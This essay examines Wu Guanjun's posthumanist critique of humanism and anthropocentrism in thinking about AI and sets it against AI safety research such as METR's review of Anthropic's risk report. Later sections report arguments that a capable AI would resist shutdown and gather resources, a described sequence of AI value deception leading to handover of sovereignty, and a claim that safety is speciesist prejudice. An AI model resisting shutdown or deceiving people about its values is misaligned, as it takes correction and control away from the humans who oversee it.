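# Wu Guanjun's critique of humanism and anthropocentrism in thinking about AI

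## Who is Wu Guanjun, and which view of the human does he oppose?

Wu Guanjun (吴冠军) is a political philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai who writes on technology, ecology and psychoanalysis. He argues that debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks rest on an inadequate picture of the human, in which people have a fixed nature, are sharply separated from machines, and are the standard for judging everything else. He proposes a posthumanist picture instead, drawing on the philosophers Alexandre Kojève, Giorgio Agamben and Slavoj Žižek.

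Wu has a doctorate in philosophy from Monash University in Australia. According to his East China Normal University staff profile, *Wu Guanjun*, he is now dean of the School of Politics and International Relations, dean of the university's Singularity Institute and head of its AI governance team. He also holds a Changjiang professorship, a distinguished chair awarded by China's Ministry of Education, and is chief expert on a national research project about postmodern philosophy.

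### From Lacan to AI

Wu came to AI late. An older staff page at East China Normal University lists him as a professor of political theory with six books, from *Multiple Modernities* (2002) to *The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2014). The last is in English and is subtitled *A Lacanian Analysis of Contemporary Chinese Thought*.

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan held that a child becomes a subject only by entering the symbolic order, his term for the system of language and rules that existed before the child was born. Entering it leaves the subject feeling the lack of a wholeness that it never had. Fantasy, in Lacan's sense, is the scene or story that covers this lack.

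Wu applied this theory to China for years. The University of Göttingen's *Guanjun Wu's brief CV* lists a 2016 article on the "fantasmatic unity" in Chinese-language discussions of China's civilizational subjectivity and a 2016 chapter on the new Chinese nationalism. In 2020 he published "The Rivalry of Spectacle" in the American journal *Critical Inquiry*, which analyzes contemporary Chinese culture by combining Lacan with Guy Debord, the French critic of a society ruled by images. In a 2021 article, he reread ancient Chinese thought in Lacanian terms.

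In this work, Wu repeatedly takes a collective self that its members treat as given, the nation or the civilization, and looks for the fantasy that holds it together. His later question about AI is close to this one, with "the human" in place of "China". This is an inference from the order of his publications, and Wu might describe his own path differently. But it would explain why a specialist in Chinese intellectual life already had an objection when people began to ask what machines would do to humanity.

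The turn shows in three Chinese books, listed here with the English titles his university uses. 陷入奇点 (*Falling into the Singularity: Political Philosophy in the Anthropocene*) appeared in 2021, with a second edition in 2023. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a force on a planetary scale. 从元宇宙到量子现实 (*From Metaverses to Quantum Realities: Towards a Posthumanist Political Ontology*) followed in 2023. A political ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist in politics, and so of what can act there. The most recent book is 再见，智人 (*See You Again, Sapiens: Techno-Politics and the Posthuman Condition*), from 2024. The first word of its title, 再见, is the everyday Chinese for "goodbye" but literally means "see again", so the title both says farewell to *Homo sapiens* and suggests a future meeting.

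Wu also wrote about ecology in the same years. "Two Critical Moments in Contemporary Chinese Technopolitics" (2021) deals with China's response to "Gaia", a name for the Earth's living systems as a whole. Another article, from December 2022, is about whether humans can cooperate across the globe as bearers of one civilization. East China Normal University describes the 2021 article as an analysis of China's unique civilizational character. That description is a little odd, because five years earlier Wu had treated talk of Chinese civilizational unity as fantasy, but the wording may be the university's and not his.

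Wu therefore encountered AI as one upheaval among several. In most writing on technology, "the singularity" is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence improves faster than people can follow. Wu uses the word more broadly. In December 2023 he led a conference in Shanghai whose theme named climate change, AI, great-power competition and the American-led decoupling of technology as "intersecting singularities". Most of the speakers in China Daily's *Experts debate AI, climate change and global tech wars* discussed rivalry between states and how to regulate AI. Wu, in the newspaper's paraphrase, said instead that technology affects most aspects of life, not only human life, and that the changes under way may "fundamentally change what it means to be human or 'intelligent'".

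The subtitles of Wu's books are better evidence of his philosophy than a sentence or two at a conference, which many people who disagree with him could also have said. Wu takes a side by using "posthumanist" and "posthuman", technical terms with their own literature, in the subtitles of two consecutive books.

English readers can follow Wu closely up to this point, but not much further. In English there are *The Great Dragon Fantasy*, the psychoanalytic articles and a survey chapter on contemporary Chinese social and political thought in a 2021 Routledge handbook. None of these has AI in its title. The three books on technology and the posthuman are in Chinese, as are the two articles on ecology and most of his more than one hundred journal papers.

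### Humanism and anthropocentrism

In this debate, humanism is the view that human beings have a distinctive nature and worth that should be the basis of ethics and politics. Philosophers have looked for that distinctive nature in reason, free will, language and conscience. Anthropocentrism is the habit of treating human beings as the centre or measure of value and knowledge.

Many people are both humanist and anthropocentric, but neither view requires the other. Suppose a town council has to decide whether to drain a marsh. One councillor is a humanist who believes that reason and free will give people a dignity that no other creature has. She concludes that people, being the only ones who can have duties, have duties to the birds in the marsh, whose lives matter for their own sake. She is not anthropocentric, because she does not make human beings the measure of value. Her colleague is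 anthropocentric but not a humanist. He thinks people are clever apes with no essence and no special dignity, but he votes to drain the marsh because he counts only what the residents gain or lose.

The difference matters for judging Wu because an argument against one councillor's view may not apply to the other's. Proof that there is no fixed human nature would count against her view but not his, because he never relied on one.

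### The human in the AI debate

Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which developers train to predict text. Guo Yike, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, explained them in an interview with Wang Jianfeng (王建峰) and Yang Xue (杨雪) (2026), *在碳硅纪元重新定义"生而为人"* (roughly, "redefining what it is to be born human"). He said that a baby gets to know the world before learning to talk, whereas a language model starts with a huge amount of text, learns the statistical links between words, and uses them to build an understanding of the world at the level of language. It answers by repeatedly predicting the most likely next word. Guo added that models have since progressed from answering questions to using tools, planning tasks and correcting themselves.

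If language and reasoning are what set people apart, such systems are awkward for a humanist. One reply predates ChatGPT and comes from a panel discussion that the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报) (2017) printed in July 2017. An engineer asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecast that inorganic beings would replace organic ones, and the panellist Yu Hai answered that machines have intellect but no consciousness. They may learn what people like, he said, but they have no heart and so cannot grasp why anyone loves *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He granted that algorithms could manage most people, whose habits are already largely mechanical, but not the very few discoverers and creators whose minds obey no algorithm and who set the rules for algorithms. This concession leaves most people out of his defence of humanity, and his claim about discoverers is less convincing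 now that AI systems overturn mathematical conjectures.

Tang Shiqi (唐士其) and Pang Xun (庞珣) (2025), two professors of international relations at Peking University, put the humanist case more carefully in *人工智能与国际关系学* ("AI and the study of international relations"). They define human nature by two capacities, *ren* (仁, benevolence) and *zhi* (智, intelligence), both of which grow out of free will. They argue that AI imitates intelligent activity and the expression of kindness but has no inner experience of either, so it is like a human without being one. They want their discipline to put the human back at its core. Their argument does not depend on any task that machines fail at, so no new model can refute it. But it does depend on inner experience, which nobody knows how to measure in a machine. Chen Yun (陈云) (2025) goes further in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("digital and intelligent governance in the AI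 age"), issuing a humanist manifesto that calls for a new Renaissance and makes holding fast to human subjectivity its first principle of action.

The anthropocentric strand is clearest in Wang Xingfu (汪行福) (2023), *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("the arrival of post-Anthropocene civilization and ChatGPT's ultimate question"). Wang, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, asks whether an AI with human-like consciousness would dethrone humanity and take its place, which assumes that there is a supreme position and that someone must hold it.

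These authors illustrate the kind of view that Wu opposes, though he may not have had any of them in mind. Sun Xiangchen (孙向晨) and colleagues (2026) also criticise this view. In *哲学 AI* ("philosophical AI"), they complain that one branch of the philosophy of AI has got stuck trying to build an "ontological isolation" between humans and machines, meaning a separation in their being. Guo also rejects part of the humanist position. He says that an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, and that a model's thinking is likewise real even though its mechanism is different. Yet he thinks people should define value while machines carry out the work. Like the second councillor, he accepts that humans are not the only ones who think but still keeps them at the centre.

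In the debate about AI risk, alignment means making AI systems act as their developers or users intend, or in accordance with human values. It is hard because a model's behaviour comes from training instead of being written line by line. Engineers feed text and code into a very large network of numerical connections, which repeated calculation then adjusts. Even the people who start the training cannot tell from the result why it behaves as it does. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described such systems as grown more than designed. He admitted that no laboratory has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning them, as the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm").

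An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, according to *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, Hazel's (2020) review of his book *The Precipice*. Ord's estimate covers all sources of risk, including AI.

A critic of humanism would start by questioning the phrases "human values" and "humanity's prospects". People who use these phrases assume that we know who the humans are and what is worth preserving about them. But much alignment work aims only to make AI do what a user asked, which requires no theory of human nature.

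### Posthumanism and transhumanism

Posthumanism is the critique of humanism that denies a fixed, privileged boundary between humans and animals, machines or things. Transhumanism aims to enhance human beings through technology and keeps many humanist ideals, such as progress and mastery over one's own condition. The essay *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* (2023) ("the transhuman, the posthuman and possible human alienation") calls transhumanism the heir of humanism. It explains that posthumanists stress how much humans overlap with other species and depend on nature, while transhumanists stress that genes can change, so people can improve themselves.

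Transhumanism and critical posthumanism are easy to confuse because both use the word "posthuman". For transhumanists, the literary theorist Stefan Herbrechter explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, the posthuman is a goal, the being that people will become once they have overcome their biological limits. Critical posthumanists, including Herbrechter, use the figure of the posthuman to show that nobody has ever agreed on what being human is. They want to get past humanism, and their main target is its insistence that people differ in their very being from animals and technical objects. They argue that people became what they are through long entanglement with both.

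Herbrechter thinks people's power over the planet gives them a special responsibility for its other inhabitants, and he warns them against arguing themselves "out of the picture". He is equally wary of attempts to put the human back at the centre, which he mocks as a wish to make the human great again. Tang and Pang's programme would presumably fit that description. Herbrechter also concedes that posthumanist theorists have often failed to notice how well their talk of hybrids and dissolving boundaries suits the technology companies.

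Giving up anthropocentrism does not by itself make someone a posthumanist in Herbrechter's sense. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces a line of techno-utopian politics back to early transhumanism. Influenced by cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, its adherents came to centre "Life itself" instead of the human, but they still dreamed of overcoming every natural constraint.

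Chinese usage of "posthuman" adds to the confusion. In *Post-human Social Landscapes and Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal of Wu's university, Li and Wang (2020) write that most posthumanists regard technology as the key to a posthuman society. They describe three versions of that society: an automated industrial society, a society of cyborgs, and a society after the technological singularity. Herbrechter would call nearly all of this transhumanism. A Chinese reader who picks up a book on the "posthuman condition" could therefore reasonably expect it to be about either transhumanism or posthumanism in Herbrechter's sense.

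Wu's translation of Agamben's *Homo Sacer* suggests which view of the human he opposes. The book studies how sovereign power reduces people to "bare life", life without legal or political protection. Someone who comes to AI from that book will ask who gets to count as human before asking how to build a better model.

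## Why does he think the humanist view of AI fails?

*Homo Sacer*, the book that Wu translated, takes its title from a figure in archaic Roman law. Anyone could kill the *homo sacer* ("sacred man") without committing murder, but nobody could offer him as a sacrifice, so he stood outside both human and divine law. Agamben made him the model for bare life. For Agamben, sovereign power is the power to suspend the law, and the Nazi camps were the extreme case of its use. Seven years later, in *The Open* (2002), he asked how people decide whose life is fully human.

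### The anthropological machine

Part of Agamben's answer comes from Carl Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century naturalist who gave species their two-part Latin names. Linnaeus could find no bodily feature that clearly separated people from apes. He described the other entries in his catalogue, but beside *Homo* he wrote only the Latin for "know yourself". Agamben concluded that *Homo sapiens* is more a device by which people recognise themselves as human than a species with a defining property. He called this device the anthropological machine, a metaphor for the scientific, legal and political practices that define the human by excluding something as not human.

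In the modern form of these practices, people take a being who is already human and treat part of it as animal. Agamben's example is the speechless ape-man that the zoologist Ernst Haeckel proposed in the nineteenth century as the link between apes and people. If language makes people human, the ape-man has to be a human being without language. Agamben argues that scientists constructed this creature by subtracting speech from a speaking person and calling the remainder an animal. He considers the ape-man harmless, but he thinks the same procedure produced the Nazi image of the Jew as a non-human inside humanity a few decades later.

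The ancient form works in the opposite direction, by treating an animal as partly human. Agamben's main examples are the slave, the barbarian and the foreigner, whom the ancients regarded as animals in human shape. Agamben holds that no fact settles who is human, so in both forms people have to keep deciding it, and those they exclude have only bare life. He wants to understand both forms in order to stop them, not to judge which is better.

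Agamben writes about animals, so applying his argument to AI takes a further step. A discussion of the philosopher Yuk Hui's *Kant Machine* in the art and theory journal e-flux (2026) describes one such step. Descartes explained animals and bodily functions as automata and reserved thought for the immaterial mind. From then on, philosophers could use the machine, as they had used the animal, to mark what a thinking being is not.

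A language model produces speech without having a human body, the reverse of Haeckel's ape-man, who had a human body but could not speak. Agamben does not make this comparison, since his book appeared twenty years before ChatGPT, but it shows why a reader of Agamben would be suspicious when people respond to each new model by redefining humanity.

Wu published an essay on AI in 2017, 人工智能与未来社会：三个反思 ("AI and the society of the future: three reflections"). In *The Posthuman Condition and Chinese Educational Practice* (2019), he traces Chinese anxieties about education to AI, which makes money spent on schooling a riskier investment, and asks whether education is merely a humanist enterprise. He objects to schooling as one-way discipline that adults impose on children, and wants exchanges among everyone and everything involved, including non-humans. Agamben's idea fits this case rather well,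 because the kind of school Wu criticises treats the child as both human and not yet human.

### Kojève and the end of history

Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré, lectured on Hegel in Paris from 1933 to 1939, with Lacan in the audience. In his account, animals desire things such as food, while humans also desire recognition from other people. Two people who both want recognition fight for it until one of them, more afraid of death, becomes the other's slave. The master gains little, because he is recognised only by someone he does not respect. The slave has to work, and he educates himself by reshaping the world.

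For Kojève, history consists of these struggles and this labour. It ends when a universal state recognises all its citizens equally. He dated that end, at least in principle, to Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806.

He gave two answers to the question of what people then become. In a footnote to the published lectures (1947), he wrote that the end of history would not be a catastrophe, because people would live on as animals in harmony with nature. War and philosophy would disappear, and so would the human being in the strict sense, who rejects the world as it is and tries to change it. Art, love and play could remain.

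Kojève later saw a problem with this. In a note for the second edition, he wrote that if people became animals again, they would put up buildings as birds build nests and give concerts as frogs and cicadas do. Their speech would shrink to signals, like the supposed language of bees. For a while he thought the American way of life already came close to this, but a visit to Japan in 1959 changed his mind. In the tea ceremony, Noh theatre and flower arranging, he saw people keeping up forms that had lost all historical content. He called this snobbery. Since no animal can be a snob, he decided people might stay human after history by living for form alone.

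A critic of humanism can take from Kojève the idea that being human is an activity, which can stop, rather than a nature that people keep whatever they do. AI makes this idea less abstract, because the slave in Kojève's story becomes human through work, and machines are taking over work. Wu's 2019 article raises a similar concern. It describes two prospects under the posthuman condition, the end of education or lifelong education, and its sources include a news report on Foxconn cutting 60,000 jobs as robots replaced workers. The similarity to Kojève may be accidental, though, because the bibliography lists Agamben, Lacan and Žižek but nothing by Kojève.

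Kojève's theory is also awkward for a posthumanist to use, because all of it depends on a sharp line between animal and human desire. Wu can use it to argue against a fixed human nature, but hardly against a privileged boundary between humans and animals. Agamben, who discusses the footnotes early in *The Open*, complains that Kojève paid too much attention to struggle and death and missed how modern states had begun to manage people's animal life, meaning their health and reproduction.

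### The argument in five steps

Together, these ideas form an argument against the humanist view of AI. The version below is reconstructed from Agamben's books and the posthumanist position of Wu's 2019 article, and Wu might word or order it differently.

1. People have defined "the human" by marking some beings as not human or not yet human, and they have drawn this line through humanity as well as around it.
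2. Those on the wrong side of the line lost protection, so others could enslave or kill them with impunity.
3. People who debate AI apply a test of the same kind. They rank beings by some capacity, usually intelligence, and tie worth or authority to the rank.
4. Machines may come to exceed people in that capacity.
5. By this test people would then rank below machines, so the test cannot protect them.

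The second step is that defining some people as less than human helped to permit violence against them. Slaveholders would have wanted labour under any definition of the human, but a definition that excluded slaves made it easier to take their labour. This claim is weaker than saying that humanism caused the violence, and much easier to defend.

Most of the trouble is in the third step. Some humanists do rank people against AI, as Wang Xingfu does when he asks whether AI will push people off their throne. Han Shuifa (韩水法) (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, starts *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("humanism in the age of AI") from the challenge that AI poses to the supremacy of the human intellect. He warns that a superintelligence that surpasses people in every intellectual respect could dominate, enslave or even destroy them. He wants people to keep improving their intellect and consciously promote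 their own physical and cultural evolution. He therefore accepts that people are competing with AI, and his answer takes his humanism a long way towards transhumanism.

Others do not rank at all. Yuan Wei (袁伟) (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule or to serve human beings?"), argues from Marx's theory of history that AI differs fundamentally from people, and that its dangers depend on the economic system in which people use it. Tang and Pang, who base their case on inner experience, also draw a boundary instead of a scale, so steps 4 and 5 do not apply to them. Wu would need the first two steps against these authors. He could say that whoever draws a boundary around humanity can redraw it to leave people out. Yu Hai's defence of a creative few, in the Wenhui Bao discussion, comes close to doing so.

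Later developments in AI have supported the fourth step. Wu's 2019 article cites an October 2017 news report on a new version of the Go program AlphaGo. After teaching itself for three days, the new version won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Since then AI has outdone people at much more than board games. Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("reflections on the continuity theory of AI"), nevertheless doubts that a single ladder runs from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence. He sees breaks in it, for instance where a tool becomes an agent. If he is right, "above" has no single meaning. This does not weaken Wu's argument much, because Wu only has to show what follows for people who believe in the ladder.

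The fifth step could be a claim about power or about worth. Han's warning about enslavement concerns power, and a much more intelligent system might overpower people. But no moral theory restrains a being that ignores it, so this danger is no more an objection to humanism than to any other moral theory. If the step is about worth, it applies only to people who think worth rises with intelligence, and many humanists do not. Kant, for example, gave all rational beings the same dignity, regardless of how intelligent they were.

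### Suffering and rights

Many philosophers would not use intelligence as a test of moral standing. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer based *Animal Liberation* (1975) on the same idea, arguing that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. On this view, a person with severe dementia keeps every claim that rests on her capacity to suffer. A machine that proves theorems but feels nothing has no claims, and if it does feel something, it counts too, without lowering any person's moral standing.

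A defender of Wu could answer that sentience, the capacity to feel, is one more entry test, and that people have applied this one badly too. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain. Descartes's followers made a similar claim about dogs. Relying on sentience can also bring back ranking. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a theory which simply adds up happiness would require giving it everything. A machine with a richer inner life than ours might be such a creature.

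This answer shows that a test for sentience can be wrong and do harm, but it does not fix the third step. The doctors were wrong about a fact, and research on how babies respond to surgery helped to correct them. Someone who cares about suffering always has a reason to look for it where others have missed it, which someone who defines humanity by intelligence does not. Nozick's monster is a problem only for theories that add up welfare, not for those that give each individual rights. The ranking argument is therefore strong against Wang's throne and parts of Han's programme, but weak against most of modern ethics.

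Human rights raise a different difficulty for Wu. After the Holocaust, the members of the United Nations responded to exclusion with more humanism, stating in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Abolitionists had appealed to a shared humanity long before that. Even if the idea of the human has been used to exclude people, it has also been their best argument against exclusion, so a critic who rejects it should offer them another.

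Agamben's reply in *Homo Sacer* builds on Hannah Arendt's study of stateless people between the world wars. The rights of man should have protected precisely the refugee who had lost everything except her humanity, but she had nobody to claim them from, because only states enforced rights, and they enforced them for citizens. Agamben points out that the French revolutionaries of 1789 had already declared the rights of "man and citizen" together, and that the Nazis took care to strip Jews of their nationality before sending them to the extermination camps.

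This argument is powerful as history, but it proves only that rights need someone to enforce them. Arendt concluded that everyone needs a "right to have rights", meaning membership in some political community, which is a demand to extend protection to all human beings. Later treaties on refugees and stateless people partly met this demand. Jacques Rancière also objected in 2004 that people without rights have used these declarations to claim them, as Olympe de Gouges did for women during the French Revolution. Agamben's account of bare life largely leaves out people who do that. His reply also offers no way to protect people from a powerful machine, which would presumably take institutions too.

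### Is AI a subject?

A humanist who no longer relies on intelligence to distinguish people from machines might argue instead that people are subjects and machines are not. Žižek agrees, but for reasons few humanists would accept.

For Žižek, following Lacan, a person becomes a subject in the symbolic order, which always has a gap in it. Words get their meaning from their differences from other words, and no set of words is complete. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, a talk he gave in Munich in May 2026, Žižek says that a person tries to express herself fully in words and fails, and that "this failure is the subject". There was no complete subject beforehand that better words could have expressed. Language then has to mark the place of what it leaves out, and it does so with a word that has no content of its own. The box for "other" on an official form works similarly, since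 it covers only what the rest of the form misses. Žižek's own example is Marx's "Asiatic mode of production", which he regards as a container for every economy that did not fit Marx's other categories.

He argues that a language model has the differences between words but not the gap. To the model, the world outside its text is only something not yet known, never a riddle that concerns it. He quotes the Slovenian philosopher Alenka Zupančič, who holds that people become subjects by wondering what others want from them beyond what those others say. She doubts that ChatGPT wonders this about its users, though they wonder a lot about ChatGPT. Žižek calls the result "knowledge without a knower".

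The weak point of Žižek's argument is that it is hard to test. A reader who commented on the talk objected that chatbots do behave hysterically when they cannot give people what they want, and cited Google's Gemini, which in 2025 got stuck in loops calling itself a disgrace. Developers also train models to work out what a user means but has not said. Žižek could reply that this is only behaviour. But his definition of the subject does not mention consciousness or lived experience either, so it is hard to see what evidence would count for or against him.

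Part of this supports Wu's argument. If the subject is a gap, nobody can measure it, so there is no basis for ranking people against machines. Žižek also attacks the belief that AI must need us. In the film *The Matrix*, computers keep human beings alive as batteries, and he reads this as a consoling fantasy in which people stay at the centre of the machines' world. He concludes that AI could in principle go on reproducing itself without any humans. This clearly rejects anthropocentrism, but Žižek is not entirely consistent, since earlier in the talk he says that the machines would fall apart if people disappeared.

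Still, Žižek limits Wu's argument more than he supports it, because he restores a boundary between people and machines and wants to defend what lies on the human side. Dai Yuchen (戴宇辰), a colleague at Wu's school, has used the same theory in this way. Dai's *技术奇点及其限度* ("technological singularity and its limitations", 2024) calls the "negative subject" of Lacan and Žižek the solid core that can still exist after we have fallen into the singularity, a phrase that recalls the title of Wu's 2021 book. Žižek's view is also incompatible with that of Sun Kaiqi (孙凯奇) and Wang Jue (王珏), who criticise anthropocentrism in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* ("rebuilding the paradigm of AI governance") and propose treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance.

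Žižek's boundary between subjects and non-subjects would exclude even some humans. He says that someone whose brain was fully connected to a computer through an implant would keep her memories, longings and fears but would no longer be a subject. Picking out a non-subject among human beings looks uncomfortably like the modern form of Agamben's machine. Žižek draws no conclusion about such a person's rights, but Agamben's history gives some reason to worry that others might.

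Wu could avoid the conflict by separating subjects from actors. His 2019 article relies on actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found. Latour counts as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens, including a speed bump that slows drivers down. An AI system is clearly an actor in this sense, whether or not it is a subject. But Wu would still be combining Latour's account, in which people and machines act side by side in one network, with Žižek's, in which an absolute difference separates them. If Žižek is right about that difference, the humanists were right to look for a boundary but looked for it in the wrong place.

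## What does he propose instead, and how does it differ from AI safety research?

Wu's proposal is closer to Latour than to Žižek. In his 2019 article on education, he calls the exchanges he wants between people and non-humans "intra-actions". He also wants the actor-network to replace the "linear framework of progressivism and representationalism". Progressivism here presumably means the idea that a child develops in stages into a finished adult. Representationalism is the belief that knowledge is a mental picture of a separate world, which a teacher can pass on to a pupil.

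The article appeared almost four years before ChatGPT, so anything it implies about chatbots or AI safety is an extrapolation.

### Intra-action

The word "intra-action" comes from Karen Barad, an American philosopher and physicist whose *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007) Wu cites. Barad rejects the assumption behind "interaction" that two things first exist, each with its own properties, and then affect each other. A physicist can set up equipment that gives an electron a definite position or a definite momentum, but not both. Barad follows Niels Bohr in concluding that the electron has no definite position apart from an arrangement that measures it, and extends this conclusion to everything else, including people.

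The extension is a big leap, and many physicists do not accept Bohr's interpretation. But the idea is plausible when applied to people, even without the physics. For example, a person becomes a teacher only by having pupils, and teaching changes both the teacher and the pupils.

When a student writes an essay with ChatGPT, a university that thinks in terms of interaction sees an author and a tool, and asks how much of the essay each produced. On Barad's view, the university should also ask what kind of writer the student is becoming, since she works out what she thinks during the exchange, and what kind of product OpenAI is making from exchanges like hers.

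Yuk Hui's *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023) describes how some universities banned ChatGPT at once and newspapers announced the end of education. AI seemed to have conquered *logos*, the Greek word for speech and reason by which classical philosophers had defined human nature, and people panicked at the "further loss of existential territory". But people can lose territory to machines only if there was a border between them. Under the lifelong education Wu proposed in 2019, people would keep changing together with their machines instead of defending such a border.

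In *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (2024), Celis Bueno and Markelj make a similar objection to some of ChatGPT's sternest critics, starting with the linguist Emily Bender. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages from their patterns alone. When a bear attacks one islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help her because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Celis Bueno and Markelj consider Bender's perspective anthropocentric and insufficient for understanding language models.

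A current model would give the islander decent advice, so the story's prediction now looks wrong. Its conclusion about meaning might still be right, but Wu doesn't need to refute it, because a system can change the people who use it whether or not it understands them.

A more awkward objection for Wu comes from Wei and Ma, who deny in *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology* that the posthuman era has arrived. They describe three stages in the life of the cyborg, by which they mean a person who enhances herself with technology. Internet platforms established a new way of thinking, mobile devices made it part of daily life, and people are now beginning to work with machines on more equal terms. Wei and Ma argue that none of this has changed the basic form of human existence. They recommend slowing down, and they regard those who announce a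 posthuman era as technological optimists who overlook how devices make people's lives more alike.

If Barad is right, stone axes and writing also made people what they were, so the theory doesn't depend on a new era having begun. Wei and Ma's objection therefore doesn't affect the theory, but it does count against any claim that AI in particular has brought about the posthuman condition. Because Wu writes of education "in the age of artificial intelligence", he has to explain what AI adds that earlier tools did not.

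### A comparison with METR

Safety researchers usually ask a narrower question. One example is METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave as its best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

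METR was concerned with enormous harm from models that do not do as their developers intend. Wu's remarks at the Shanghai conference in 2023 suggest that he is concerned that technology may change what it means to be human. Either could happen without the other. People might come to depend on a perfectly obedient AI for friendship, judgement and work until they were hardly recognisable, and reviewers checking for misalignment would find nothing wrong. Conversely, a disobedient AI could kill millions of people without changing anyone's idea of what it means to be human.

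METR looked for danger in what the models can do, what they might be inclined to do, and the safeguards around them. An actor-network theorist spreads the causes much more widely. Wu's bibliography includes *Vibrant Matter* (2010), in which the political theorist Jane Bennett analyses the blackout that hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003. She counts computer programs, profit motives, legislation and the electricity itself among the contributors, and doubts that any individual could bear full responsibility for the result. The official investigators listed fewer causes: an Ohio utility had let trees grow too close to its power lines, and its alarm software had failed without the operators noticing. Congress passed a law in 2005 that made reliability standards for the grid compulsory. Bennett may well be right about the causes, but the investigators' list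 was more useful for preventing another blackout.

Wu seems to treat capitalism as one of the important wider causes. East China Normal University lists among his recent work a December 2022 article titled "Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Technocene", and writers who use the word "Capitalocene" blame the ecological crisis on capitalism instead of on humanity as a whole. His 2019 article cites an accelerationist manifesto, which calls for freeing technology from capitalism, and a news report on Bill Gates's suggestion that robots that take people's jobs should pay taxes. His citations are weak evidence of what he believes, but they suggest that he would look at who owns a model as well as how it behaves.

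Part of METR's review supports this wider view. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much because of a decision about what to publish, rather than anything in a neural network.

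The practical advice differs more. A laboratory that took METR's criticism seriously would improve how it detects misalignment and strengthen its monitoring. Wu's sources suggest something closer to constitutional reform. In *Politics of Nature* (2004), which Wu cites, Latour proposes an assembly where spokespersons represent non-humans alongside people and anyone left out can appeal. Applied to AI, this might mean that before a company released a model, someone would have to speak for the translators who would lose work to it and for the river that cools the data centre.

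That could be a good way to settle conflicts between known parties, but it does not help much if one of them is lying. Sun and Wang, whose account keeps two subjects in balance, face this difficulty. They fear "reverse value alignment", in which values flow from AI to people in three stages: value deception, the handing over of sovereignty, and "reverse colonization". They propose to align humans and AI first in their identity as subjects, their cognitive basis and their life cycle. But noticing the deception in the first stage would require researchers who test models for concealed aims, whatever Sun and Wang think of anthropocentrism.

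### Fearing AI without humanism

The usual argument for fearing that people will lose control of AI is about goals and means, and does not depend on a theory of human nature or on humans having built the system. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. Whatever goal a system has, it is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and acquires more resources. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody made survival one of its goals.

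Calling the outcome bad does require a further premise, that something of value would be lost, but people can disagree widely about what that is. Suppose the town council with the marsh hands its land over to a system that optimises only for crop yields and cannot be stopped. The humanist councillor objects because the residents have lost the power to govern themselves. Her colleague objects when the system ploughs up their gardens. A posthumanist who shares neither view can object on behalf of the birds.

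METR also doesn't have to believe that people are entitled to rule, only that they are, for now, the ones who can notice that a system is going wrong and stop it.

Anthropocentrism does become an issue when someone asks whether it would matter if machines replaced people altogether. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Page had stopped giving humans a privileged status and concluded that safety was a form of prejudice. Wu's framework does not commit him to this conclusion, because he can deny that people are the centre of a network and still care whether they are in it. But the framework does not rule the conclusion out, so a safety researcher would reasonably want to know where Wu stands.

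### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, its models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. The questions that follow apply the two approaches, but come from neither METR nor Wu.

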